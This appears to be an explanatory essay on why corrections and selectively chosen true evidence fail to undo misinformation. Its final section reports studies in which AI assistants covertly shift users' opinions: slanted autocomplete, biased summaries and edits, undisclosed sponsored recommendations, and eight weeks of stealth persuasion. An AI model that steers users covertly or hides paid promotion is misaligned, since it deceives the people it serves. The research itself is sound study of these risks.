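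An even split of the points would have put 15 on the false answers, so people who had never read the false report had almost no opinion. The report added about six points even after it was corrected. That is a difference of 0.69 SD, less than half the 1.52 in the original experiment. With so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29. In a similar attempt in 2019, Connor Desai and Reimers found no difference between the groups, but their control group read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty, so the controls had also encountered the idea of paint and gas.

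An experiment about a minibus accident avoids this ambiguity, because few people would think of the false detail on their own. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, told 125 students that the passengers were elderly people returning to a nursing home. Four of the five groups later read that the passengers were not elderly. The researchers then counted how often students referred to old age in their answers, for example by explaining that frail passengers had struggled to get out.

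| What students read | Average references to elderly passengers (maximum 20) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06 |
| Correction only | 4.04 |
| Correction, after a general warning that reporters don't always check facts | 3.36 |
| Correction, after a warning that explained the continued influence effect | 2.12 |
| Correction that added who the passengers were (college hockey players) | 2.22 |

The plain correction made so little difference that the difference could have been due to chance. In a second experiment, Ecker and colleagues combined the detailed warning with the hockey players, and 17 of 42 students still referred to elderly passengers at least once. Nobody did so in a comparison group that had read about young passengers throughout. Most of the 42 remembered the correction, and the average number of references hardly changed when the researchers left out those who didn't. Distrust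 of the correction didn't seem to be the reason either, since students who said they doubted it made no more references than those who believed it, although the researchers asked only 17 people about this.

The hockey players probably helped because they gave students a replacement for the false detail. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (2025) explains that people build a causal account of an event and often prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one.

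The effect doesn't always appear. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) tested whether a withdrawn accusation continues to damage a person's reputation, and found a small effect in one experiment and none in two others. A 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies and found that misinformation still had an average effect equivalent to about 0.1 SD after it was corrected. That is far smaller than the effects in the fire and minibus experiments, which suggests that the effect is unusually strong in stories with a missing cause.

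Even a small effect of this kind is hard to detect from outside. If someone asks the woman whether drinks taxes cost poor families a tenth of their food budget, she will say that they don't, and that the website withdrew the figure. But she may have concluded from the figure that the politicians behind the tax don't care about the poor, and she has no particular reason to reconsider that opinion when she gives up the figure.

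### Four conditions for undoing an influence

Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke gave the general problem a name in 1994. *Mental contamination* is a judgment, emotion or behaviour that a person doesn't want to have and that results from mental processing she is unaware of or cannot control. Whether an influence counts therefore depends on the person's own standards. On their account, someone can undo the contamination only if she meets four conditions in order:

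1. She is aware that something has influenced her.
2. She is motivated to correct for it.
3. She knows in which direction it pushed her and how far.
4. She has enough control over her thinking to adjust by that amount.

Source confusion tends to keep the first condition from being met, since a person who misremembers where she learned something will look for influences in the wrong place. The students in the minibus study who remembered the correction had an obvious reason to suspect the false detail, and they could presumably have left old age out of their answers if they had noticed themselves using it. For most opinions the third condition is the hardest to meet, because the person has to know what she would have thought without the influence.

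Suppose the woman's support for the tax is now 45 out of 100 and would have been 55 without the article. The true effect, *e*, is −10. She doesn't know this, so she estimates the effect as *ê* and subtracts that from her present opinion, which leaves an error of *e* − *ê*.

If she estimates that the article lowered her support by 4 points, she moves up to 49. She has under-corrected and is still 6 points too low. If she is alarmed to learn who paid for the article and estimates that it lowered her support by 25 points, she moves up to 70. This over-correction leaves her 15 points too high, further from 55 than before she adjusted. Adjusting brings her closer only if she gets the direction right and her estimate is less than twice the true effect.

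Knowing the average effect from a good experiment doesn't solve this. Suppose the article lowered Dev's support by 40 points and didn't change Ana's, Ben's or Carla's, for an average effect of −10. If all four add 10 points to their present opinions, Ana, Ben and Carla end up 10 points too high, while Dev is still 30 points too low. The group's average is now right, but the average size of an individual's error has risen from 10 points to 15.

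Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib (2010), describe the results of experiments that warned people about a biasing influence as seemingly contradictory. Some warnings removed the bias entirely, while others led people to adjust too little. A frequently cited example of over-correction is *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* (Strack, Schwarz and colleagues, 1993). In that study, 83 students did a task that brought certain character traits to mind, then gave their opinion of someone whose behaviour had both good and bad sides. Their opinions leaned towards those traits, but leaned away from them if the researchers had reminded the students of the task.

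This is thin evidence. The study was small, and Strack and colleagues say only that the reversal may result from correction. Similar research has also held up poorly since. In a well-known 1979 experiment by Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer, bringing traits to mind had influenced people's opinions in the same way. Many laboratories jointly repeated that experiment in 2018 and found almost no effect. If the first task hardly influenced anyone, the reminded students had little to over-correct.

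### What corrections and advance warnings achieve

A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to correct false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. The average effect was 0.11 SD, which could have been due to chance. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues replied in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that this figure mixed two different things.

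*Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) illustrates an error in a meta-analysis of corrections with an imaginary study in which people read that eating ants cures COVID. If a correction lowers belief in the claim by 20 points but leaves it 20 points higher than before they read the claim, the meta-analysis would count the first result as +20 and the second as −20. The average is zero, although the correction removed half of the false belief. When Simmons separated the two kinds of result, corrections reduced false beliefs by 0.48 SD, and 0.39 SD of false belief persisted.

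Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, say they never claimed that corrections had no effect, and they estimate the reduction at 0.39 SD. They combined the results to find out whether the correction or the false claim had the stronger effect, and because only 28% of the experiments had measured both. That is a legitimate question, but the critics are right that readers will take "not successful" to mean that corrections don't work. Chan and Albarracin add that studies in which corrections failed seem to be missing from the published record, so the reduction may be smaller than it looks. Simmons advises against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the studies behind them are so different.

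The effect of corrections also partly wears off. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, had people rate the accuracy of unfamiliar headlines, presented like social media posts, and then showed them corrections of some of the false ones. Belief in the corrected headlines immediately fell by roughly half a standard deviation or more. It partly recovered over the following week or month, but even after a month people believed corrected headlines less than uncorrected false ones. The most durable corrections repeated the false detail with a label and then gave the true one.

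On average, repeating a false claim to correct it didn't make people believe it more, as some psychologists had feared it would. But a fair number of individuals did end up believing some headlines more than they had at first. In an earlier study that Wahlheim and colleagues discuss, belief returned mainly when people had forgotten that there had been a correction.

The results are similar outside the laboratory. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, finds that corrections reduce false beliefs without eliminating them. It cites an experiment by Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood in which fact-checks reduced false beliefs in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

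*Prebunking* means warning people before they encounter a false claim. The most common method is *inoculation*, which shows people a weakened example of a misleading argument and explains what is wrong with it. *Vaccination against misinformation* (2022) found that inoculation reduced the continued influence effect. The content of a warning seems to matter a lot. The detailed warning in the minibus experiment roughly halved references to elderly passengers compared with a correction alone, while the general warning had no clear effect. Ye and colleagues likewise found that telling people some statements might be false did not measurably weaken the illusory truth effect. Asking people to judge each statement's truth on first reading reduced the effect to 0.10 SD.

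The best evidence on how long prebunking lasts comes from five experiments with 11,759 participants that Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published in 2025. Texts and videos could still have an effect after a month, while the effects of online games wore off faster. Reminders helped, which suggests that people lose the protection largely because they forget what they learned.

Prebunking and other measures against misinformation can also make people doubt true information. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of inoculation games in 2023 and concluded that players had become more inclined to call any headline false, without getting better at telling true headlines from false ones. Emma Hoes and colleagues reported in 2024 that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false statements in the United States, Poland and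 Hong Kong, but also made people more doubtful of true ones.

### How gullible are people?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than all this suggests. He reasons that if listeners had usually lost out by believing what others told them, they would have evolved to stop listening, so people must have ways of filtering what they hear. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. Mercier thinks these filters err on the side of rejecting too much.

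He also points out that attempts at mass persuasion mostly fail. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American election campaigns, and their best estimate was that canvassing, mail and advertising had no effect on whom people voted for in general elections.

Mercier adds that people can profess a false belief without doing much about it. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring. One believer arrived with a rifle to free the children, but most people who claimed to believe the story did not attempt a rescue, and some left the restaurant a bad review. If they had believed the rumour the way they believed the pizzeria existed, they would presumably have called the police. This is a good reason to be wary of surveys that count believers, though beliefs that nobody acts on directly may still affect how people vote.

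Some of the experimental evidence supports Mercier. Ye and colleagues suggest that repetition works less well for headlines than for trivia because people read headlines more cautiously. They cite a meta-analysis by Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay in which participants could generally tell true news from false and were more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. Participants in the study by Wahlheim and colleagues rated true headlines higher than false ones even though they knew little about the topics.

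False news also reaches fewer people than is commonly thought. Nir Grinberg and colleagues studied the Twitter feeds of more than 16,000 American voters during the 2016 election and found that 1% of them accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that such sources made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption. People who see a lot of false news have mostly sought it out, so their exposure may be more a result of their opinions than a cause.

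Source confusion and continued influence are real despite these findings, since judging claims by their source does little good once people forget where a claim came from. The findings do suggest that outright falsehoods from disreputable websites explain only a small part of what most people believe. But Grinberg and Allen counted visits or exposure to outlets that researchers had already classed as unreliable. Their totals would have left out an article on an ordinary website that contained one invented figure, or one that misled readers using only true statements.

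## How selected true statements mislead

Suppose the trade association follows up its article with a leaflet listing five studies, each of which found that a drinks tax did not improve people's health. A fact-checker looks up all five and finds that they exist, that the researchers were competent and that the leaflet summarises them accurately. The leaflet may still be badly misleading, depending on which studies the association left out, and readers cannot tell from the leaflet whether it left out any.

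### Five studies and four ways to choose them

Suppose each study, independently of the others, has a 2/3 chance of supporting the association's claim if the claim is true and a 1/3 chance if it is false. One supporting study then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If only five studies exist, and the association would have listed them whatever they found, five supporting studies multiply the odds by 2^5 = 32. A reader who started at 50% should be 97% sure that the tax does nothing.

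Now suppose the association had 20 studies on file and prints five favourable ones whenever it can find that many. If the claim is true, the association will almost certainly find five. Even if the claim is false, about a third of the studies will support it by chance, and the association will find at least five 85% of the time. The leaflet is nearly as likely to appear either way, so it raises the odds that the claim is true by a factor of only 1 divided by 0.85, or about 1.18. For a reader who started at 50%, the probability that the claim is true rises to 54%.

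| How the five studies got into the leaflet | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only five exist, and the association would have listed them whatever they found | 32 | 97% |
| The association had 10 and shows five favourable ones whenever it can | 4.3 | 81% |
| It had 20 and shows five favourable ones whenever it can | 1.18 | 54% |
| It had 20 and lists every favourable one | 1/1024 | 0.1% |

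In the last row, the other 15 studies must have gone against the claim, so the leaflet is strong evidence that the tax works. The reader sees the same leaflet in all four cases. To judge it as evidence, she needs to know how many studies there were and how the association chose among them.

Readers need to know how the studies were chosen as well as how many there were in total. If the association had picked the five largest of the 20 studies without looking at their results, the likelihood ratio would be 32 again. Every writer has to leave things out, and this does no harm as long as the choice doesn't depend on which way the evidence points.

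Readers seldom know the selection rule, and even slight suspicion should make them give a source's evidence much less weight. If a reader is 99% sure that only five studies exist, but sees a 1% chance that the association picked its favourites from 20, the likelihood ratio drops from 32 to about 11. With a 10% chance of picking, it drops to about 2.5. Unanimous evidence is a reason to suspect selection, because an honest source with five studies will rarely find that all five agree (13% of the time even if the claim is true), while a source that picks from 20 can nearly always find five that do.

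### When silence gives a source away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that withholding bad news shouldn't work on a wary audience. Milgrom (2008), *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, includes the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one model's lifetime costs. The customer might reasonably wonder what he chose not to show her.

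Suppose furnaces come in five equally common grades of efficiency, from 1 to 5. Each seller knows his furnace's grade and can show a certificate or say nothing, but he can't forge one. If nobody showed a certificate, buyers would expect a grade of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by showing theirs. Buyers would then expect a silent seller to have a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so sellers with a 3 would gain by showing theirs too. The average among silent sellers would then fall to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would do the same. In the end only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers can infer their grade. Economists call this *unravelling*, and it requires no regulator or fact-checker.

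It also requires that sellers be unable to lie and that showing the certificate cost them nothing. Buyers must know which way the seller wants to push them, know that he has a grade to show, and draw the right conclusion when he doesn't show it.

The leaflet doesn't meet the condition that readers know there is something to show. If half of all sellers never had their furnaces graded, a perfectly logical buyer would expect a grade of about 2.6 from a seller who stayed silent, and sellers with a 1 or a 2 could hide among the ungraded indefinitely. In the same way, a reader who doesn't know that 15 other studies exist can't hold their absence against the association.

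The economist Wioletta Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* models almost exactly this situation. An expert who may be biased advises someone who can verify each argument but not how many arguments there are. In every equilibrium (a state in which neither person would gain by changing strategy), the biased expert exaggerates the case for his side but doesn't suppress everything against it.

The leaflet arithmetic suggests why. For a reader who sees a 10% chance that the association picked from 20 studies, a unanimous leaflet has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 if a source that picks would print five favourable studies. If such a source would instead print four favourable studies and one unfavourable one, a leaflet with that mixture has a ratio of 3.0, because honest sources often have mixed results. The association would persuade her more by including an unfavourable study, so including some evidence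 from the other side is weak proof that a source is being fair.

The audience fares better in some other models. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026), the sender investigates in secret but can misreport her findings only to a limited extent. The receiver assumes the worst about every message and ends up learning everything she discovered. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) studies firms and campaigns that use personal data to decide what to tell each person, and shows that the recipients can benefit as well as the senders. For example, a buyer who cares only about running costs may be glad to hear about nothing else. Whether recipients benefit depends on how much competition the firms face and on whether people realise that the information is tailored.

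Real audiences seem less suspicious than unravelling requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game in a laboratory. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who had to act without knowing what the sender had withheld. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they received repeated feedback.

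Senders also predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and those who expected receivers to be more credulous withheld more. In the furnace example, if buyers take silence to mean a grade of 2.5, sellers with a 1 or a 2 will keep quiet because it benefits them, and buyers will overestimate those furnaces by a full grade on average.

It's hard to know how large such errors are outside the laboratory, but there are reasons to expect them to be larger. The receivers in the experiment knew that the sender had something to disclose, whereas readers of a leaflet often don't. The woman will also never get repeated feedback, because nobody will tell her afterwards what the missing studies found.

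### A propagandist who shares only real results

The tobacco industry used this kind of selection on a large scale. In December 1953 the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to use science of their own to fight the evidence that smoking causes cancer. In 1954 the committee they set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised whatever research was favourable to smoking. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway documented the campaign in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). The campaign's effect is harder to judge, because smoking was already part of everyday life and the companies also gave money to politicians.

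Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model to find out whether such a campaign could work in principle. Scientists in the model compare an old treatment, which succeeds half the time, with a new one that is in fact slightly better. They know that the new one is either a bit better or a bit worse, but not which. Each round goes as follows:

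1. Every scientist who thinks the new treatment is probably better tries it on a fixed number of patients.
2. Scientists share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
3. Policymakers, who start out sceptical of the new treatment and do no research, update on the results of the scientists they listen to.
4. A propagandist looks through all the results, picks out those that make the new treatment look worse, and sends them to every policymaker.

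The propagandist invents nothing and does not influence the scientists. In many runs of the simulation, the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

In one of the paper's settings, 20 scientists each try the new treatment on 10 patients per round, and it works 55% of the time. About 26% of these studies will have more failures than successes by chance, so the propagandist has around five such studies to share each round. An average study has one more success than failure, so a policymaker who listens to 10 scientists hears of 10 more successes than failures. But the propagandist also shows her the five or so unlucky studies, which together have about 16 more failures than successes. Overall, she hears of about six more failures than successes, and her odds that the new treatment is better typically fall by about two-thirds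 every round. She would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists to make any progress towards the truth.

Part of the damage comes from double counting, because the policymaker hears some unlucky results from both the scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the pattern stayed much the same. Without double counting, the policymaker in the example would need to listen to nine scientists.

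The propagandist relies on studies that point the wrong way by chance. If the new treatment worked 70% of the time, only about 5% of the 10-patient studies would do so. If it worked 55% of the time but each study had 1,000 patients, fewer than one in a thousand would. Adding more scientists often makes the problem worse, because policymakers only have time to follow some of them, while the propagandist can search everyone's results.

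Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run his own studies and withhold unwelcome results. If he can afford to study 1,000 patients, his best strategy is to run 1,000 studies of one patient each. He can then publish only the 450 or so failures, making it look as though the treatment never works. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly favor the treatment. But running studies is expensive and people may discount industry research, so sharing other people's results is often the better strategy.

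Journalists can unintentionally have a milder version of the same effect. In another variant, policymakers got all their information from a journalist who reported one result for each side every round, in the spirit of the "Fairness Doctrine" that American broadcasters had to follow from 1949 to 1987. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, because the favourable results were stronger on average. But they often moved much more slowly than if the journalist had reported two results at random, and their beliefs were never more accurate.

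These results depend on the strong assumption that policymakers treat everything the propagandist sends as a random sample of the research. They are like a reader who multiplies her odds by 32 instead of 1.18. The unravelling argument makes the opposite assumption, that the audience is as suspicious as possible. In laboratory experiments, people fall somewhere in between. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers might protect themselves by adjusting for filtered evidence, and that a model alone can't establish what happened with tobacco. They think the model and the historical record together make a strong case that the campaign delayed regulation. That seems reasonable, though neither indicates how long the delay was.

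### Vaccine stories on Facebook

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) compared how much false posts and true but misleading posts had discouraged Americans from getting COVID-19 vaccines. They reasoned that a post's total impact depends on how much it changes the mind of someone who sees it and how many people see it.

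Allen and colleagues measured persuasion in survey experiments with 18,725 participants. Participants saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories and said whether they intended to get vaccinated, according to *Study*, a CIDRAP news report on the research. Other people rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political slant. The researchers used these responses and ratings with machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links about the vaccine that circulated on Facebook between January and March 2021, then weighted each prediction by the link's number of views.

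| | Links that fact-checkers flagged as misinformation | Unflagged links that encouraged doubt about vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million (0.3% of views of vaccine links) | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect when someone sees one | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated fall in intention to vaccinate, per US user | 0.05 percentage points | 2.28 percentage points |

The unflagged links had about 46 times the impact of the flagged ones, almost entirely because far more people saw them. A single *Chicago Tribune* story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, reached more than 50 million users and had more than six times the views of all the flagged links combined.

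The doctor did die, and the authorities were investigating. But when a country vaccinates millions of people, some of them will die within two weeks of the injection by coincidence, and at least one of those deaths will make a striking story. Such a headline would probably appear whether or not the vaccine was dangerous, so it is poor evidence of danger. To judge the risk, a reader would need to know how many people had the vaccine and how many of them would have died anyway. The headline could mislead her without anyone intending it to, because newspapers report unusual events and not the millions of people who feel fine after an injection.

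The exact figure of 46 is uncertain. Nobody ran an experiment on Facebook itself, and the effects of nearly all the links were predicted from a sample of 130 headlines. Participants reported whether they intended to get vaccinated, not whether they did. The per-user totals also depend on how the effects of many headlines add up in one person, which is difficult to test. Still, even if the figure were five times too high, the unflagged links would have had about nine times the impact of the flagged ones.

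The figure's meaning is more open to dispute. Allen's dissertation, *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale*, describes the sceptical content as factually accurate and puts the ratio at roughly 50. But fact-checkers look at only a small share of what circulates, so some of the unflagged links may have contained errors that nobody checked. Flagged posts may also have had few views partly because Facebook reduced their reach. If so, the study shows that falsehoods had little effect under moderation, but does not show how much they would have had without it.

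A fall in vaccination intentions also does not prove that a story misled anyone. An accurate report of a real side effect could reasonably make some readers more hesitant. The estimates measure how stories influenced readers, not whether a story left them with a false picture.

### Making the selection rule visible

The obvious way to supply the missing total and selection rule is to make people record both before the results come in. In *preregistration*, researchers enter a study in a public registry in advance, stating what they will measure and how they will analyse it. A reader of the leaflet could then look up how many drinks-tax studies had started and ask what happened to the other 15.

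Drug companies must tell the US Food and Drug Administration about the trials they run in support of a new drug. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the agency's records on 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them. The agency considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and companies had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a form that made them look positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the agency considered only 51% positive.

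Requiring registration may also change what researchers report. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things changed over the same years, including the treatments that new ones were compared against.

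A registry only helps if someone compares the registered plan with the published paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and reported in 2019 that 58 of them had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The journals published these papers even though the registered plans were available to them. Researchers can also write a plan so vague that it rules nothing out, or run small pilot studies quietly and register only the ones that look promising.

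Even perfect compliance with preregistration would not have stopped the propagandist in the model. He shares studies that honest scientists carried out and published in full, and a registry doesn't help a policymaker who reads his pamphlet without checking it against the registry. Systematic reviews are a better defence against him, because reviewers decide in advance how they will search and what they will include, and then report everything they find. But they can't include trials that nobody published or registered, so they also depend on preregistration. Most of what people read has no registry at all. Newspapers, for example, don't declare beforehand which deaths they will report.

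Weatherall and colleagues prefer to reduce the supply of misleading results. They suggest that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, that scientists pool small studies before publishing them, and that universities give more credit for a rigorous study that finds nothing than for several surprising but flimsy ones. In the model, these changes leave the propagandist with less to share. Smaller research groups might be worse off, though pooling would avoid some of that.

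A sponsor can also get around all of these measures by choosing which questions scientists study. Weatherall and colleagues recount that the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper's research on asbestos. The research was sound and correctly linked asbestos to lung cancer, which helped the industry by giving people something other than tobacco to blame. Weatherall and colleagues also describe drug companies that funded trials showing that certain heart drugs reduced irregular heartbeats. Later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs were killing patients. A registry of the earlier trials could have been complete and accurate, but every trial in it would have measured irregular heartbeats instead of deaths.

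## How AI assistants shift opinions without being noticed

Suppose the woman now opens an AI writing assistant to write to her city council about the drinks tax. The assistant could influence her opinion by suggesting wording as she types, summarising the debate with a slant, or recommending something because a company paid for the recommendation. She would see every word it produced, but she wouldn't know that all the suggestions leaned the same way, what a different summary would have included, or who had paid.

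Short experiments have found effects of suggested wording and undisclosed promotion, some of them large. An eight-week experiment found almost no effect on a political opinion, and how to interpret the short experiments depends a lot on why the longer one found so little.

### Suggested wording

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published two preregistered experiments on autocomplete in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about the use of standardised tests in education. One group saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had set up to favour testing. As they typed, a phrase of about 24 words appeared, and they could press tab to add it to the essay.

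A second group wrote without help, and a third did the same after reading a list of the model's arguments. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to disguise the survey's purpose.

On a five-point scale, the people who had seen suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the unaided group. Answers on such scales often have a standard deviation of a little over 1, which would make the effect about 0.4 standard deviations. This was larger than the effect of the list of arguments, so the arguments alone don't seem to account for it. But the suggestions may simply have got more attention, since people can skim a list, while a suggestion appears in the middle of the sentence they are writing.

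About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their attitudes were also closer to the model's position. Williams-Ceci thinks seeing a suggestion may be enough to shift someone's attitude. That is plausible, but people weren't randomly assigned to ignore the suggestions. Someone with plenty to say in favour of testing would have needed less help and would also have agreed with the model beforehand.

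The second experiment, with 1,097 people, allows a better comparison because the researchers had asked for everyone's opinions weeks earlier. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The more advanced GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who began an essay on whether the death penalty should be illegal with "In my view". The model completed the sentence to say that it should be illegal because the constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Participants' opinions again moved towards the position the model suggested, while those of people who wrote unaided did not.

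Roughly three-quarters of the participants who received help called the assistant's suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most disagreed that it had influenced their thinking. People whose opinions had just moved towards the model's may well have found its suggestions more balanced than they would have before. Most of the denials could also be true, because the average shift of half a point could come from a quarter of the participants moving by two points each. The experiments show that the suggestions changed a fair number of opinions without most people reporting it, but they can't show whose denial was wrong.

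Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations for the shift. People may bring their stated opinion into line with what they have written, they may infer their opinion from their own essay, or they may find the model's arguments easier to recall when they answer the survey. The first two would also fit Bem and McConnell's essay writers, who moved towards a position they had defended and then misremembered their old one. They account less well for the shift in people who rejected every suggestion, unless the suggestions still changed what those people wrote. If the third is right, the shift might fade once people recall other arguments, but this is unknown because the researchers measured only short-term effects.

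### Slanted summaries and edits

Someone who asks an assistant to summarise or explain a subject may never read anything else about it. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation*, researchers led by the Oxford Internet Institute recreated a feature that explains posts to readers on the social network X, and tried it on posts about abortion. The explanations by Grok, X's AI model, were more supportive of pro-life posts than of pro-choice ones. A reader who saw the explanation of only one post could not have noticed the imbalance. The finding doesn't establish that such explanations change readers' opinions.

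An assistant can also introduce a slant when it edits someone else's writing. The same researchers asked models from several companies to improve social media posts on contested topics. The models changed the positions the posts expressed, even when the researchers told them to preserve the original meaning. Different models shifted the posts in similar directions, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty.

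The Oxford researchers then simulated how these small changes might spread through networks based on data from X and Facebook, and opinion in the simulation gradually shifted. They measured the changes to the posts, but the shift in opinion depends on how the simulation assumes people respond to what they read. The autocomplete experiments give some reason to worry that writers may also come to agree with posts the assistant has altered, but the Oxford study didn't test this.

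### Undisclosed promotion

Advertisers have a motive to influence what an assistant recommends. In Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response*, computer scientists describe asking 179 people to do everyday online tasks with one of three chatbots. One was ordinary, one inserted undisclosed advertisements, and one labelled its sponsored suggestions. When someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, the chatbot with undisclosed advertisements would recommend a particular calorie-counting app as though this were unbiased advice.

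The advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse on many tasks, yet many participants preferred its answers. Half of the participants whose chatbot labeled its advertisements still said they hadn't noticed any advertising language.

The study is small, with about 60 people per chatbot. Many participants said the chatbot had affected their decisions, but people are poor judges of what influenced them, so their answers are only a rough guide to the strength of the effect. The answers do suggest that some people knew the advice had influenced them but didn't know it was advertising.

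In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) ran two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 people picked an e-book to receive from a large catalogue, using either a traditional search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others, and people unaffected by promotion would have picked one about 20% of the time. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored books.

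That effect is very large, perhaps because few people have a firm opinion about which e-book they want, and someone who asks for a recommendation has invited the chatbot to influence her. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, we also know that the chatbot would have promoted them whatever their merits. In most political cases, it is unclear whether the influence depended on the truth.

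### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

These experiments exposed participants to the influence and gave them a reason to engage with the subject, whereas ordinary users choose their own topics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but afterwards had one conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

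Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The estimate for stealth persuasion is imprecise relative to its size. If the three groups were roughly equal in size, chance could easily move the difference between two of them by 0.06 SD in either direction. The true effect could therefore be zero, or it could be more than twice the estimate, which would still be far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

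The one-point shift also differs from a one-point swing in a referendum, because the chatbot pushed each person away from their own view, moving supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. Someone trying to win a vote would push everybody the same way, and would gain little from people who already agreed.

### Explaining the gap

One likely reason for the gap is that the topic seldom came up. People use chatbots for recipes, e-mails and homework, and could go weeks without mentioning, say, import tariffs. Suppose a stealth conversation has the same effect as an open one, 0.36 SD. If about 9% of users had one such conversation (0.034 divided by 0.36) and the rest had none, the average effect would be 0.034 SD. We could then learn very little from the average about how strongly the chatbot influenced the people it reached.

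The delay before measurement probably contributed too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month after British participants talked about politics with GPT-4o. David Rand, a senior author of the research, instead says in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. In Kalla's experiment, a stealth conversation could have happened at any time in the eight weeks, so a month is a reasonable guess at the typical delay.

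The table shows how many users would need to have had one full-strength conversation to produce Kalla's result, depending on how much of the effect remained at the final survey.

| Share of the effect that survived | Users who would need to have had one conversation |
|---|---|
| All of it | 9% |
| Half | 19% |
| 40% | 24% |
| A third | 28% |
| A tenth | 94% |

Fading alone could explain the gap only if it removed more than 90% of the effect, much more than it removed in the studies Rand describes. Rare exposure and ordinary fading together could explain the gap without extreme assumptions. But the studies measured how much of the effect lasted after conversations devoted to a single political subject, and people may forget a passing remark much faster.

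It matters less, I think, that participants in the autocomplete experiments wrote out the argument themselves. -- 

Active involvement seems to help persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but that difference is far too small to explain a tenfold gap. In Kalla's own experiment, people who had the open conversation changed their opinions substantially without writing an essay for the chatbot.

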